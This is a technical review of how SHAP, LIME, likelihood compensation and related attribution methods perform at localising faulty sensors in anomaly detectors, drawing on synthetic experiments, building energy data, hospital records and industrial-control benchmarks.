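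The error rate cannot depend on the sign of the correlation. Reversing the sign of every reading from sensor 2 changes a correlation of −0.8 to 0.8 but does not affect sensor 1 or its fault. In the formula for $\phi_1$, $\rho x_2$ and $\rho^2$ stay the same, so the Shapley value of each sample is unchanged, and so is the error rate. The proof wrongly treats as positive a coefficient that has the same sign as the correlation. The simulated error rate of 3.1% is also too low, since no test based on the two readings can have an error rate below 10.6% with these settings. The formula gives the Shapley test an error rate of 11.9% for either sign. With these corrections, the Shapley test beats the single-sensor test at every nonzero correlation and comes close to the optimum.

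That holds only if sensor 1 is the only sensor that might be faulty. Fang and Blum's classifiers choose between a fault at sensor 1 and no fault at all, and both hypotheses assume that sensor 2 is healthy. If the suspected fault in the two-thermometer example is an offset of 3, the best threshold for $\phi_1$ is 0. On a hot day with both sensors working, the input $(3,3)$ gives −7.2, and the test correctly finds no fault. If sensor 2 sticks at 0, the value rises to 14.1 and the test wrongly attributes a fault to sensor 1. The optimal classifier for both readings together gives 23.7 and makes the same error, so the Shapley averaging is not the cause. Neither classifier can identify the fault at sensor 2, because neither hypothesis includes it.

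## Twenty redundant sensors, five of them faulty

When twenty sensors measure the same quantity, a few that disagree with the rest are suspect, and a useful explanation of the alarm should identify them. Frye and colleagues tested whether SHAP does this, in an early demonstration of the harm that spliced inputs can do. They used synthetic data, so they knew which sensors were at fault in every alarm.

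### The experiment

Frye and colleagues generated eight datasets, each with 10,000 rows of 20 readings. In each row, a hidden quantity $z$ was 0 or 1 with equal probability. In 99% of the rows, every reading was $z$ plus independent, normally distributed noise. In the other 1%, the outliers, the first five readings followed the opposite value, so if $z$ was 0, they lay near 1 while the other fifteen lay near 0. Each dataset had a different noise level, with standard deviations from 0.01 to 0.15. Even at 0.15, the two values of $z$ are nearly seven standard deviations apart, so the noise practically never makes a 0 look like a 1.

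The detector was an isolation forest, which splits the data at random values of randomly chosen features and flags points that take only a few splits to separate from the rest. It identified the outliers with 100% accuracy in every dataset, so any later errors came from the explanations, not from missed or false alarms.

Frye and colleagues counted an explanation as wrong if the five faulty sensors did not receive the five largest attributions. With marginal replacement, about a quarter of the explanations were wrong at the lowest noise level and two thirds at a noise level of 0.15. With conditional replacement, the error rate was far lower at all noise levels. In one outlier they show, marginal replacement gave the healthy seventh sensor a larger attribution than three of the five faulty ones.

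The criterion is strict, because a ranking fails if even one of its top five sensors is healthy. A random ranking would pass only once in 15,504 attempts, so the marginal attributions clearly contained information about the fault. Still, an engineer who replaced the five top-ranked sensors would often have discarded a working sensor and kept a faulty one.

### How splicing creates new outliers

Suppose that the fifteen healthy sensors read 0 and the five faulty ones read 1. When only ten of the healthy readings are known, marginal replacement keeps those ten zeros and copies the other ten readings from a background row. In half of the background rows, $z$ was 1, so the spliced input has ten zeros and ten ones, and the detector reports an outlier even though the input contains none of the faulty readings. Given the ten zeros, $z$ is almost certainly 0, so conditional replacement fills the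 gaps with values near 0 and the detector reports no outlier.

Frye and colleagues found this pattern in the forest's scores. For subsets without the five faulty sensors, conditional replacement gave scores that matched those of real data. Marginal replacement gave a very different distribution, including outliers that the splicing created. When the five faulty readings were known, its scores also differed from those of real outliers.

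A noise-free version, simple enough to work out by hand, shows how much of the error splicing explains. Let the detector return 1 if any two readings disagree and 0 otherwise, and let all background rows be healthy. The value function then takes only a few values:

| Known readings | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Only healthy sensors, or only faulty ones | 1/2 | 0 |
| At least one of each | 1 | 1 |

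With conditional replacement, the output jumps from 0 to 1 when the known readings first include both a healthy and a faulty sensor. Three quarters of orderings begin with a healthy sensor, and in those the jump comes with the first faulty one. The five faulty sensors therefore share 3/4 of the total, or 0.15 each, and the fifteen healthy ones share 1/4, or about 0.017 each. With marginal replacement, half of the jump comes with the first sensor in each ordering, so half of the total is spread evenly over all twenty. The other half is divided as before, which gives each faulty sensor 0.1 and each healthy one about 0.033.

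Splicing therefore halves the gap between faulty and healthy sensors but does not, by itself, reverse the ranking. The wrong rankings must also involve the forest's own scores, which are less regular than this idealised detector's. Frye and colleagues point to the model's uncontrolled behaviour on unrealistic inputs. The forest, which picks its features at random, may also rely more on the seventh sensor than on some of the faulty ones. In that case the attribution would describe the detector correctly but still mislead the engineer about which sensors are faulty.

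The same calculation works for any number of faulty sensors. With $k$ faulty sensors out of $n$, a faulty sensor's attribution exceeds a healthy one's by a factor of $(n-k)/k$ under marginal replacement and by the square of that factor under conditional replacement. For five out of twenty, the factors are 3 and 9. For one out of two, both are 1, which matches the two-thermometer example, where conditional replacement also failed to find the fault. If most of the sensors fail in the same way, both methods rank the healthy ones highest, so the success of conditional replacement in this experiment depends on the faulty sensors being a minority.

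This design also prevents the error that marginal replacement made with the thermometers, where it favoured the reading further from the average. Here, 0 and 1 are equally far from the average of 0.5.

Some implementations draw every unknown reading separately, which also breaks the relations among the unknown readings. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) calls this variant joint-marginal and reports that analysts rated it the clearest of the versions they saw. But it would be useless for the idealised detector. Twenty readings drawn separately agree only about once in 524,000 draws, so the output with no inputs known is already almost 1. That leaves almost nothing to divide among the sensors, and every attribution is close to zero.

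### The dispute over the two replacements

Researchers disagree about whether results like these count against marginal replacement. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend it on causal grounds. They distinguish a property of the world, such as the temperature of a tank, from the number that a program receives for it. Changing the temperature would change the readings of neighbouring sensors, but overwriting the number in one input slot leaves the other slots as they were. A measure of the overwritten number's effect should therefore keep the usual joint distribution of the other inputs, as marginal replacement does. The argument relies only on the fact that the inputs cause the output, and requires no knowledge of how the quantities in the plant affect one another.

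On this view, Lundberg and Lee were wrong to define SHAP with the conditional expectation, and the marginal expectation their software uses as a shortcut is correct. Janzing and colleagues wrote partly to stop others from changing the software to estimate the conditional expectation more accurately.

Their main objection to conditional replacement is that it can credit an input the model never uses, like the pump's flow meter. Suppose the model is $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$ and its two binary inputs are always equal, with 0 and 1 equally likely. For the input $(1,1)$, the expected output is 1/2 before either value is known. Learning that $x_2=1$ reveals that $x_1=1$, which raises the expected output to 1. Conditional replacement therefore gives each input 1/4, while marginal replacement gives 1/2 to $x_1$ and nothing to $x_2$.

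Chen and colleagues observed the same effect in health-survey data from 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Conditional attributions gave some of the credit to body mass index, which the model did not use, and reduced the shares of the inputs it did use. Chen and colleagues consider this useful because it can reveal that a model depends indirectly on a characteristic its designers left out. In a plant, though, it could lead an engineer to inspect a sensor unconnected to the alarm.

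The opposing side, which includes Frye and colleagues, holds that a model's behaviour on impossible inputs is irrelevant. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) formalises this view by proving that, for a class of functions defined on a grid, marginal SHAP values can become completely uninformative about the model's behaviour on real data when those data lie on a manifold. Changing a function only off the manifold can produce any desired SHAP values without altering its output on any data point. This is a worst case, since a trained model can't take arbitrary values between its training points, but it rules out a general guarantee that marginal SHAP values are informative about behaviour on real data.

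Frye and colleagues also checked what conditional attributions measure. Using survey data with ten yes-or-no answers about drug use, they trained a separate random forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of answers to predict whether a person had taken LSD. They then used the Shapley formula to divide the gains in accuracy among the answers. The result agreed with the conditional attributions of one forest trained on all ten answers. Conditional replacement therefore measured how much each answer helps to predict the outcome, rather than how the forest uses it.

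Attributions averaged over a dataset can also divide a model's accuracy among its inputs, but marginal replacement can make these shares badly misleading. Frye and colleagues trained a network to tell younger from older abalone, a kind of shellfish, using their weights and lengths, which are closely related. Marginal replacement gave one measurement a large negative share of the accuracy, which suggested that the network would do better without it. The shares stayed positive with conditional replacement. Such a negative share could mislead an engineer looking for the sensor that has reduced a model's performance, even if every sensor were working.

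The experiments on each side assume part of their conclusion. Janzing and colleagues tested the replacements on linear models and defined the true attribution as the coefficient times the input's distance from its mean. This is the marginal attribution, so marginal replacement could do worse only because of sampling error. Frye and colleagues defined the true explanation of an outlier as the five sensors that broke the usual correlations. That is the right standard for fault localisation, but someone who wants to know how the isolation forest computes its score has no reason to accept it.

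*MotionBench-XAI* (Papillon, Cornelis and Miolane, 2026), a benchmark for explanations of movement and other time-varying data, describes the two replacements as different games with different correct answers. It therefore grades each method against the exact solution of its own game, which distinguishes an inaccurate estimate from an accurate estimate of something the user did not want to know.

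A fault detector has to respond to combinations of readings that a healthy plant does not produce, so the claim that impossible inputs are irrelevant is too broad for faulty sensors. The detector's behaviour is irrelevant only on combinations that neither healthy operation nor a plausible fault would produce. Five sensors on one failed power supply might well give the pattern in the experiment, but a plausible fault would not replace ten arbitrary readings with values from another row. The boundary depends on which faults can occur, and healthy data do not contain that information.

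Chen and colleagues suggest avoiding the choice between marginal and conditional replacement by rewriting the model in terms of independent quantities. In the idealised detector, the twenty readings could be replaced with their median and each sensor's deviation from it. All deviations are zero in healthy rows, and only the five faulty sensors have nonzero deviations in the faulty row. Marginal replacement of the deviations no longer creates false disagreements, and it gives each faulty sensor an attribution of 1/5 and each healthy sensor zero. The median serves the same purpose as conditional replacement and, like it, relies on most of the sensors being healthy.

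### Restricting marginal replacement to plausible inputs

Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, propose a compromise called ManifoldShap. It splices inputs as marginal replacement does, but discards those that fall outside a chosen region $Z$ of plausible inputs:

$$v_{\text{man}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S,X'_{\bar S})\mid (x_S,X'_{\bar S})\in Z\big].$$

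The region $Z$ may contain all inputs whose probability density exceeds a threshold, or those that a trained classifier accepts as realistic. As $Z$ grows, the result approaches marginal replacement. A smaller region protects better against odd behaviour off the manifold but lets correlations influence the attributions.

Taufiq and colleagues measured this trade-off with two inputs that had a correlation of 0.85 and a model that used only the first. Over 500 data points, conditional replacement ranked the unused input as most important in more than 30% of cases, ManifoldShap did so in 4%, and marginal replacement never did. They then changed the model to respond to the second input as well, but only outside a region that held 99.9% of the data. The new model was indistinguishable from the old one on the test data, but marginal replacement now ranked the second input as most important in more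 than half of the cases, compared with about 10% for ManifoldShap.

The compromise is hard to apply to faulty sensors because its definition requires the explained input to lie inside $Z$. If $Z$ comes from healthy data, a row with five contradicting sensors lies outside it. Adding the fault pattern to $Z$ is not enough. In the noise-free example, suppose one faulty reading of 1 and one healthy reading of 0 are known. Filling the other eighteen from a healthy row gives either a single 1 among nineteen zeros or a single 0 among nineteen ones. Neither fits the fault pattern, so the software discards every spliced input, leaving nothing to average.

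ManifoldShap can localise this fault, but only if the background data include earlier rows with the same fault. If these rows make up 1% of the background, as in Frye and colleagues' data, ManifoldShap gives almost the same attributions as conditional replacement, about 0.15 and 0.017.

*RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) defines plausible inputs by explicit rules instead of an estimated region. It extracts the rules from a database's structure and data. In its loan example, an applicant's age determines their recorded life stage. Kernel SHAP combined the age of 35 with the life stage "older" from another applicant's row and ranked life stage as the main reason for a rejection, with an attribution of 0.23. When RelShap excluded such combinations, life stage received an attribution of zero and age ranked first. In controlled tests, RelShap identified the dominant feature where Kernel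 SHAP, ManifoldShap and a conditional version of SHAP did not.

Such rules work well when one channel is computed from another, such as the same temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit. They help less with redundant sensors, because noisy readings agree only approximately and a fault often breaks even that approximate agreement. A strict rule that the sensors must agree would therefore exclude the row that needs explaining.

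### Estimating conditional replacements

Frye and colleagues could calculate the conditional distribution exactly because they had written the formulas that generated the data. From any set of known readings, they could calculate the probability that $z$ is 0 or 1 and that the row is an outlier, then draw the unknown readings from normal distributions around the corresponding values. The formulas also specified which five sensors would fail, so the replacements could include the fault. Engineers in a real plant have no such formulas and must estimate the distribution from recorded data, either separately for each subset of sensors or jointly for all subsets.

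For real data, Frye and colleagues developed two estimators: a generative network that fills in missing values, and a surrogate network that predicts the explained model's output directly from incomplete inputs. They scored each method by the average squared difference between the model's output on the full input and the value estimated from a subset, so lower scores are better. On the abalone data, marginal replacement scored 0.065, the generative network 0.029 and the surrogate 0.020. The surrogate also needed about a tenth as many runs of the model, but it has to be retrained for every model. The exact conditional expectation gives the lowest possible score, so the score measures how well a method estimates conditional replacement, not whether conditional replacement is the right choice.

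Work from 2025 and 2026 has made the estimates easier to obtain. *shapr* (2025) describes a software package with a wide range of estimators for R and Python. Since the most common SHAP software defaults to marginal replacement, users may take a side in the dispute by choosing a package.

*Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (Olsen and Christensen, 2026) uses TabPFN, a network pretrained on more than 100 million synthetic tables. TabPFN predicts values for a new table without further training, so it can estimate the explained model's expected output for each subset of inputs. On the abalone data with eight inputs, it improved on the best previous score by 3.3% and cut the computing time from roughly 12 hours to 4 minutes, although the two times come from different kinds of processor.

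The results were weaker for models whose output changes in jumps, such as forests of decision trees. When explaining a random forest on a wine dataset, TabPFN scored between 0.129 and 0.145, at best slightly better than marginal replacement at 0.145. Fitting a separate random forest to each subset scored 0.071 but took more than nine hours. Olsen and Christensen recommend estimators that resemble the explained model. For an isolation forest like Frye and colleagues' detector, that would mean a slower, tree-based estimator.

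Computing time also rises steeply with the number of sensors. TabPFN's fastest run on a table with 14 inputs took almost 11 hours. Twenty inputs have 64 times as many subsets, so the same procedure would take about a month if the time grew in proportion. Sampling the subsets takes less time but adds error.

Papillon and colleagues tested ten attribution methods on five synthetic datasets for which they could calculate the correct values. Generative replacements improved the explanations only when their estimates of the conditional distribution were accurate. How the inputs were grouped, for example by body joint or by time window, mattered more than how they were replaced. On real data, where the correct values are unknown, the best method depended on which of the usual quality scores was used.

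Their benchmark fills in the average of the missing values and runs the model once, whereas the usual definition averages the model's outputs over many possible values. The difference can matter for the twenty sensors because, when nothing is known, the average reading is 0.5, a value that none of them would ever report.

Most conditional methods return estimates without a margin of error. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* supplies confidence intervals, but for an input's importance across a whole population, not for its share in one alarm. These estimates are also likely to be less accurate than published scores suggest when a row contains a new fault, because the method has to extrapolate. Olsen and Christensen, for instance, tested their estimators on held-out rows from the same datasets as the training rows.

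## A building whose energy use departs from the model's prediction

The detectors in the last two examples worked from sensor readings alone. A building also has an energy meter, and its operator can compare the meter reading with what a model predicted from the weather, time of day and day of the week. When the two disagree, the operator wants to know which input is responsible. Idé and Abe (2023) argue in *Black-Box Anomaly Attribution* that LIME and SHAP are unsuited to this question because the meter reading has no effect on their attributions.

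They call the setting "doubly black-box" because the operator can query the model freely but cannot see its internal workings or training data. This is common in buildings, where different vendors often supply the ventilation, sensors and software.

### Why the measured value drops out

Let $f(x)$ be the predicted energy use and $y$ the measured one. An obvious approach is to explain the deviation $f(x)-y$ instead of the prediction. In LIME, this subtracts the same constant from every output that the linear model has to fit. The intercept falls by $y$, and the slopes, which are the attributions, stay the same. In the Shapley formula the constant appears twice in every bracket and cancels:

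$$\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-y\big]-\big[v(S)-y\big]=v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S).$$

Idé and Abe prove the same for integrated gradients, which multiplies each input's distance from a chosen baseline by the model's average slope in that input along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input. The result holds because subtracting a constant does not change a slope. Their companion paper, *Generative Perturbation Analysis for Probabilistic Black-Box Anomaly Attribution* (2023), calls a method deviation-agnostic if changing $y$ never changes its attributions.

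Suppose the model predicts 500 kW and its average prediction is 400 kW. SHAP's attributions add up to 100 kW whether the meter reads 300 kW or 700 kW, even though the building used 200 kW less than predicted in the first case and 200 kW more in the second.

The companion paper gives an example with the function $f=2\cos(\pi x_1)\cos(\pi x_2)$ at the input $(1/2,\,0)$, where the prediction is 0. LIME's attributions are $-2\pi$ for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$, whether the measured value is 1, 0 or −1. A measured value of 0 matches the prediction, so LIME gives the same explanation for a record with no anomaly as for two anomalies in opposite directions.

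Idé and Abe also show that the three methods are mathematically related. They expand the model as a power series around the input, which assumes that the model has derivatives of every order. Integrated gradients, averaged over baselines drawn from the data, equals the Shapley value up to the second-order terms. Differentiating integrated gradients and letting the baseline approach the input gives LIME's slopes. The thermometer alarm $(x_1-x_2)^2$ has no terms above the second order, so averaged integrated gradients would reproduce SHAP's misleading 8.9 and −0.1 exactly. The two methods can differ from the third order on. For $x_1^2x_2$ with both inputs at 1 and a baseline of 0, the Shapley values are 1/2 and 1/2, while integrated gradients gives 2/3 and 1/3. The cancellation of $y$ does not depend on this relationship and also holds for models without derivatives, such as random forests.

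The cancellation depends on the meter reading $y$ entering only by subtraction and having no influence on the altered inputs. Idé and Abe describe their Shapley value as conditional, but their formula fills in the unknown inputs by marginal replacement. The cancellation also works for conditional replacement, as long as the software does not use $y$ to choose the replacements.

An operator with access to old records could deliberately break the second condition by taking background data only from hours when the meter showed the same value as now. If the model is accurate, its average prediction for those hours is close to $y$, so the attributions add up to roughly $f(x)-y$. This is like choosing equally hot days in the thermometer example, but the operator in Idé and Abe's setting has no training data to choose from.

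### Likelihood compensation

Idé, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2021), in *Anomaly Attribution with Likelihood Compensation*, had already proposed an alternative, which Idé and Abe developed further. It looks for the smallest correction to the inputs that would make the measured value likely:

1. Treat the measured value as normally distributed around the prediction. Estimate the variance $\sigma^2$ from the model's errors on other records, giving more weight to similar ones. A measured value with a low probability is an anomaly.
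2. Add a correction $\delta_i$ to each input, and look for the corrections that minimise
$$\frac{[\,y-f(x+\delta)\,]^2}{2\sigma^2}+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i\delta_i^2+\nu\sum_i|\delta_i|.$$
The first term is small if the corrected inputs predict the measured value. The other two penalise large corrections, and the last one sets many of them to exactly zero.
3. Start with corrections near zero. Estimate the model's slopes by querying it with small random changes to one input at a time, adjust the corrections in the direction that lowers the total, and repeat until they settle.
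4. Read each final correction as that input's attribution.

A correction of −2 degrees to the outdoor temperature means the meter reading would have looked more normal on a day two degrees cooler. The attribution is zero if there is no deviation, and it changes sign with the direction of the deviation. In the cosine example, the correction to $x_1$ is −1/6 for a measured value of 1, zero for 0 and +1/6 for −1. The method can also find one correction for a group of records, such as the 24 hours of a day.

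A linear model shows what the measured value adds. If the model has coefficients $w_i$ and the last penalty is switched off, the solution is

$$\delta_i=\frac{w_i\,(y-f(x))}{\lambda\sigma^2+\sum_j w_j^2}.$$

The deviation determines the sign and overall size of the corrections, but their ranking depends only on the coefficients. Restoring the last penalty can remove small corrections but does not reorder the rest. For a linear model with inputs on a common scale, likelihood compensation therefore ranks the inputs in the same order as LIME's slopes, whichever sensor is faulty.

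The penalties determine which alternatives to the actual input count, as the perturbation source does in SHAP. They favour small corrections to the inputs with the steepest slopes, but a stuck or drifting sensor may need a large correction to an input with a shallow slope. Idé and colleagues note that users can design the penalty to exclude impossible inputs, so someone who knew the likely faults could account for them. The standard version does not account for likely faults, and its one-at-a-time queries can evaluate the model off-manifold.

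The energy meter may itself be the faulty sensor. Likelihood compensation allows for ordinary noise in $y$, but Idé and Abe consider the problem ill-posed for any attribution method if the error in $y$ is far larger than that. The method would still return corrections to the weather and time inputs in that case.

### Benchmarks and the office building

Idé and Abe tested the method on public datasets on Boston house prices, California house prices and diabetes progression. They trained a different type of model on each dataset and explained the records that deviated most from the model's predictions.

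The top outlier in the diabetes data was a patient whose disease had progressed less than predicted. All the methods in the companion paper, including LIME and SHAP, ranked body mass index and one blood marker highest. LIME and SHAP gave body mass index a positive attribution because the predicted progression rises with it. Likelihood compensation, which also uses the measured value, gave it a negative one, meaning that a lower body mass index would have fitted the patient's mild progression better.

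The same was often true across the five strongest outliers in each dataset. Idé and Abe counted how many of likelihood compensation's top quarter of inputs also appeared in another method's top quarter:

| Method | Boston | California | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 80% | 100% | 90% |
| SHAP | 67% | 80% | 80% |
| Distance of each input from its average | 27% | 30% | 20% |

These figures measure agreement with likelihood compensation, not correctness, since nobody knows the true cause of an unusual house price. Agreement also depends on the reference method. With the companion paper's new method as the reference, LIME's overlap on the Boston data was only 27%.

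SHAP was also slower, and its results varied with the background data. Idé and colleagues needed about an hour on a laptop to compute exact Shapley values for one Boston record, compared with several seconds for likelihood compensation. When Idé and Abe recomputed the SHAP values for one outlier with ten random background samples of 100 records each, the attribution for the number of rooms varied by more than its own size.

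For the building test, IBM's Internet of Things unit helped obtain a month of hourly records from an office building in India. A commercial tool predicted the building's total power consumption from 12 inputs describing the weather and the time. Before the analysis, the researchers interviewed ten professionals about the explanations they needed. The professionals' priorities were knowing how uncertain forecasts were and diagnosing past anomalies.

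Consumption departed clearly from the prediction on 2 October and from 18 to 20 October. LIME's attributions followed much the same weekly pattern all month, and each input's distance from its average mostly reflected changes in the weather. The researchers could not apply SHAP or integrated gradients because they had neither training data nor a natural baseline. The attributions from likelihood compensation stood out on the anomalous days. Around Thursday 19 October, the method highlighted the time of day and the two inputs that mark Saturdays and Sundays, so the building had behaved as it does at weekends.

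Both 2 and 19 October were national holidays, so Idé and Abe concluded that the building's equipment was probably fine and that the model lacked a full calendar. They report that the professionals "highly appreciated" such insights, and IBM later included the method in a software product. They give no ratings or comparison of decisions made with and without the method, so the feedback is encouraging but weak evidence of its usefulness.

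None of the highlighted inputs was wrong, since 19 October was a Thursday. The actual cause was not among the model's inputs, and the weekend inputs were the closest available substitute. An operator who read the largest attributions as a list of faulty inputs would have checked a correct calendar. The same mistake could be more expensive when looking for a degraded sensor, if the explanation showed an unmeasured change in the building as a correction to a working thermometer's reading.

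### Explaining the loss instead of the output

LIME and SHAP do use the measured value if they explain the model's loss, a number that grows with the size of its error. For the squared error,

$$(f(x)-y)^2=f(x)^2-2y\,f(x)+y^2.$$

The last term is constant and cancels as before, but the middle term multiplies $y$ by the model's output and remains. If LIME's neighbourhood is very small, its slope for $x_1$ in the cosine example would become $4\pi$, 0 and $-4\pi$ for measured values of 1, 0 and −1. The deviation-agnostic result is therefore correct for the output and the signed deviation, but it doesn't extend to every use of LIME and SHAP.

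A linear model with two sensors shows the difference. Let the energy use be exactly $3x_1+x_2$, and let the model know this formula. In the background data the two inputs are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The readings are $(0,3)$, so the model predicts 3. In one case sensor 2 has drifted upwards by 3, both true values are 0 and the meter shows 0. In the other, both sensors are right and the meter shows 3. Each cell gives the attributions of sensors 1 and 2:

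| Method | Sensor 2 has drifted, $y=0$ | Both sensors are right, $y=3$ |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, slopes of the output | 3 and 1 | 3 and 1 |
| SHAP of the output | 0 and 3 | 0 and 3 |
| SHAP of the output, background with the same $y$ | 0 and 3 | −2.7 and 2.7 |
| Likelihood compensation, very small penalty | −0.9 and −0.3 | 0 and 0 |
| SHAP of the squared error | −9 and 8 | −9 and −10 |

The SHAP rows use marginal replacement. SHAP of the output gives sensor 2 the larger attribution whether or not it has drifted. Likelihood compensation responds only to the drift, but it then gives the working sensor a correction three times as large as sensor 2's. SHAP of the squared error does best here. A negative attribution means that using the reading lowers the error, and sensor 2's attribution changes from −10 to 8 when the sensor drifts.

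The last method still has not located the fault from the record alone. The readings $(0,3)$ and a meter value of 0 could also arise if the true values were −1 and 3 and sensor 1 read one unit too high. The attributions would still be −9 and 8, but they would point to the wrong sensor. This second possibility is less likely because a true value of 3 is rare in the background data, but those data can't rule it out.

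### Swapped room labels in a hospital

Tracking the loss over many records provides more evidence than examining it for one record. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) did this in *Explainable AI for Trees* with a model that predicted how long medical procedures would take. They had four years of data on 147,000 procedures from two large hospitals, with 2,185 features for each procedure. They trained the model on the first year and simulated its use over the next three. For each procedure, they divided the squared error among the features using a version of TreeSHAP with marginal replacement and 200 background samples.

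Two-thirds of the way through the data, the researchers deliberately swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13. The average error did not visibly change, because few procedures took place in these rooms. The loss attribution for room 6 moved clearly from negative to positive, meaning that the feature had been improving the predictions and was now making them worse. Checking each feature's own statistics could miss such a swap if the rooms were equally busy. An industrial equivalent would be swapping the cables of two identical sensors.

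The same plots showed two problems that the researchers had not planted. The attribution for general anaesthesia rose sharply for a short period, which they traced to a broken link in the record system that had left a field blank. The attribution for a heart procedure, atrial fibrillation ablation, rose gradually until the feature was harming the predictions. The hospital had recorded this feature correctly, but new catheters and staffing changes had made the procedure shorter, so what the model had learned about it was out of date.

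A corrupted label, a missing value and a real change in the procedure all raised a feature's loss attribution. The researchers could see from the plots which features to investigate, but they needed information from the hospital to find the cause. Loss attributions come closer than ordinary attributions to explaining a fall in performance, but they don't distinguish a faulty input from a real change. With 2,185 features, some curves will also rise by chance, so an automatic alarm would need a threshold that allows for this.

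The approach requires the true value for each record. A hospital learns how long a procedure took soon after predicting it, and a building's meter records its actual energy use, but a gas sensor in the field may have no reference measurement. Where true values exist, the approach extends to other losses, including the rise in an image classifier's loss when its camera gets dirty.

### Later additions

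Generative perturbation analysis, introduced in Idé and Abe's companion paper, adds a measure of uncertainty to likelihood compensation. It treats the correction to each input as an unknown quantity and returns a curve showing its probability distribution. An input that hardly affects the prediction gets a flat curve, a sign that the user should not rely on its attribution.

The method draws each input's curve with all other corrections held at their most probable values, so the curves can be too narrow when several inputs could explain the same deviation. In the linear example, with sensor 1's correction fixed at −0.9, only corrections near −0.3 for sensor 2 are consistent with an accurate meter. The method would assign high confidence to that value although the true correction is −3. Idé and Abe say that the scores may not determine what a deviation means. An unusually cheap house, for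 example, may be a bargain or a sign of a poor model.

In *Causal-discovery-based root-cause analysis*, Yokoyama, Shingaki and colleagues (2024) tested whether attribution methods find the origin of a prediction error. In their simulation, $X_1$ and $X_3$ influenced $X_2$, and $X_2$ determined the target. They added a large disturbance to $X_1$ and let it spread to the other variables. Over 50 trials, LIME, averaged integrated gradients, likelihood compensation and generative perturbation analysis almost never identified $X_1$. Most of them gave the largest attribution to $X_2$, which alone is enough to predict the target. Two of these methods use the measured target value $y$, so sensitivity to $y$ was not enough to find the origin.

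Their own method, CD-RCA, did identify $X_1$. It estimates from past data which variables influence which, including the prediction error itself, and how much each variable normally fluctuates. It then replaces the unusual fluctuation in each variable with an ordinary one and lets the effect spread through the estimated system, so the altered values follow the route that the disturbance took. Finally, it uses the Shapley formula to divide the change in how extreme the error is among the variables.

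That route is wrong for most sensor faults. The disturbance in the simulation was a real event that changed $X_2$ and the target, like a valve failing in a plant. A drifting thermometer changes the model's input and prediction, but it does not change the building's actual temperature or energy use unless a controller acts on the reading. A pure measurement error therefore has no causal effect on the target, and Yokoyama and colleagues found that CD-RCA can struggle with root causes of that kind.

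## Industrial plants and spacecraft with known faults

In most industrial plants, controllers act on sensor readings, so a false reading changes how the plant runs and soon alters the readings of healthy sensors too. Several research groups have recorded or simulated faults in known components of such systems, which let them count how often an attribution pointed to the faulty one.

### How a fault spreads through a controlled process

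Suppose a controller keeps a tank of water at 60 degrees by adjusting a heater until thermometer A reads 60. Thermometer B measures the same water, but the controller ignores it. In normal operation the heater draws 10 kW, which replaces the heat the tank loses to a room at 20 degrees.

Thermometer A starts to read two degrees too high. At first A shows 62 degrees and B still shows 60, so A's reading stands out. The controller then turns the heater down until A shows 60 again. By then the water has cooled to 58 degrees, B reads 58 and the heater draws 9.5 kW, so the faulty thermometer's reading is the only one of the three values that looks normal.

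Partial-shift replacement fails here even with the right reference, although it gave the correct answer for the two outdoor thermometers. The three values would be (60, 60, 10) without the fault and are (60, 58, 9.5) with it. A's value is the same in both, so exchanging it changes nothing, and its attribution is exactly zero for any model. Conditional replacement can do better. B and the heater both indicate 58 degrees, so if the healthy data include periods at that temperature, we can infer from them that A should also read about 58.

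A stuck sensor in a control loop can do more damage, because the controller's response never brings the reading back to its target. *From Graphs to Gradients* (2026) describes an example from SWaT (Secure Water Treatment), a small but complete treatment plant in Singapore that researchers use to study cyberattacks. The attacker fixed the first tank's level sensor at a low value. The tank overflowed, and the effects appeared in components further down the line that had not caused them.

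### Manipulated components in three plants

Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024) compared attribution methods on 156 such manipulations in *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection* (ICS stands for industrial control systems). Sixty-seven of the manipulations came from recorded attacks on SWaT and on WADI, a water-distribution system also in Singapore. The systems' operators had overwritten the values of one or more sensors or actuators (components that act on the process, such as pumps and valves) for a set time and recorded how the plant responded. The other 89 came from a simulator of a chemical plant, the Tennessee Eastman process, in which Fung and colleagues set each sensor and actuator in turn to values two to five standard deviations from its average.

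Five detectors were trained only on data from normal operation. Two were statistical methods, AR and PASAD, which treat each component separately. The other three were neural networks: a convolutional network (CNN) and two recurrent ones (GRU and LSTM). Each network predicts the next value of every component from the previous 50 time steps and raises an alarm when the average squared prediction error exceeds the 99.95th percentile of errors from normal operation.

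The simplest way to find the manipulated component is to rank components by their prediction error. Fung and colleagues compared this raw-error ranking with eight attribution methods, including LIME, SHAP and LEMNA, a method related to LIME and designed for security software. They also included the saliency map, which multiplies each input by the slope of the detector's error with respect to that input.

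LIME, SHAP and LEMNA can explain only one output at a time, so the researchers applied them to the component with the largest prediction error. This limits what the attribution can reveal, because that component may have only reacted to the attack. Idé and Abe also showed that the attributions of a prediction do not depend on the measured value, so the measurements that set off the alarm only determine which prediction is explained.

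In a preliminary test, Fung and colleagues took a window of normal data, treated the network's prediction as the true outcome, and then shifted a single input by two standard deviations. SHAP, LEMNA and the saliency map identified the shifted input best. LIME did worse, so the researchers did not test it on the attacks.

The final score is the manipulated component's position in the ranking divided by the number of components, averaged over all detected manipulations. A score of 0.2 means the component was on average in the top 20%. Random rankings would score about 0.5.

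At the moment of the alarm, raw error put the manipulated component first in 39% of cases for the CNN, 30% for the GRU and 24% for the LSTM. The two statistical detectors managed 8% and 18%, probably because they can't take relations between components into account. SHAP, LEMNA and the saliency map all had worse average ranks than raw error. Each cell below gives the scores for the CNN, the GRU and the LSTM, and lower is better:

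| Method | At the alarm | With a window that starts with the manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Raw error | 0.187, 0.141, 0.171 | 0.164, 0.146, 0.177 |
| Saliency map | 0.257, 0.221, 0.248 | 0.164, 0.150, 0.192 |
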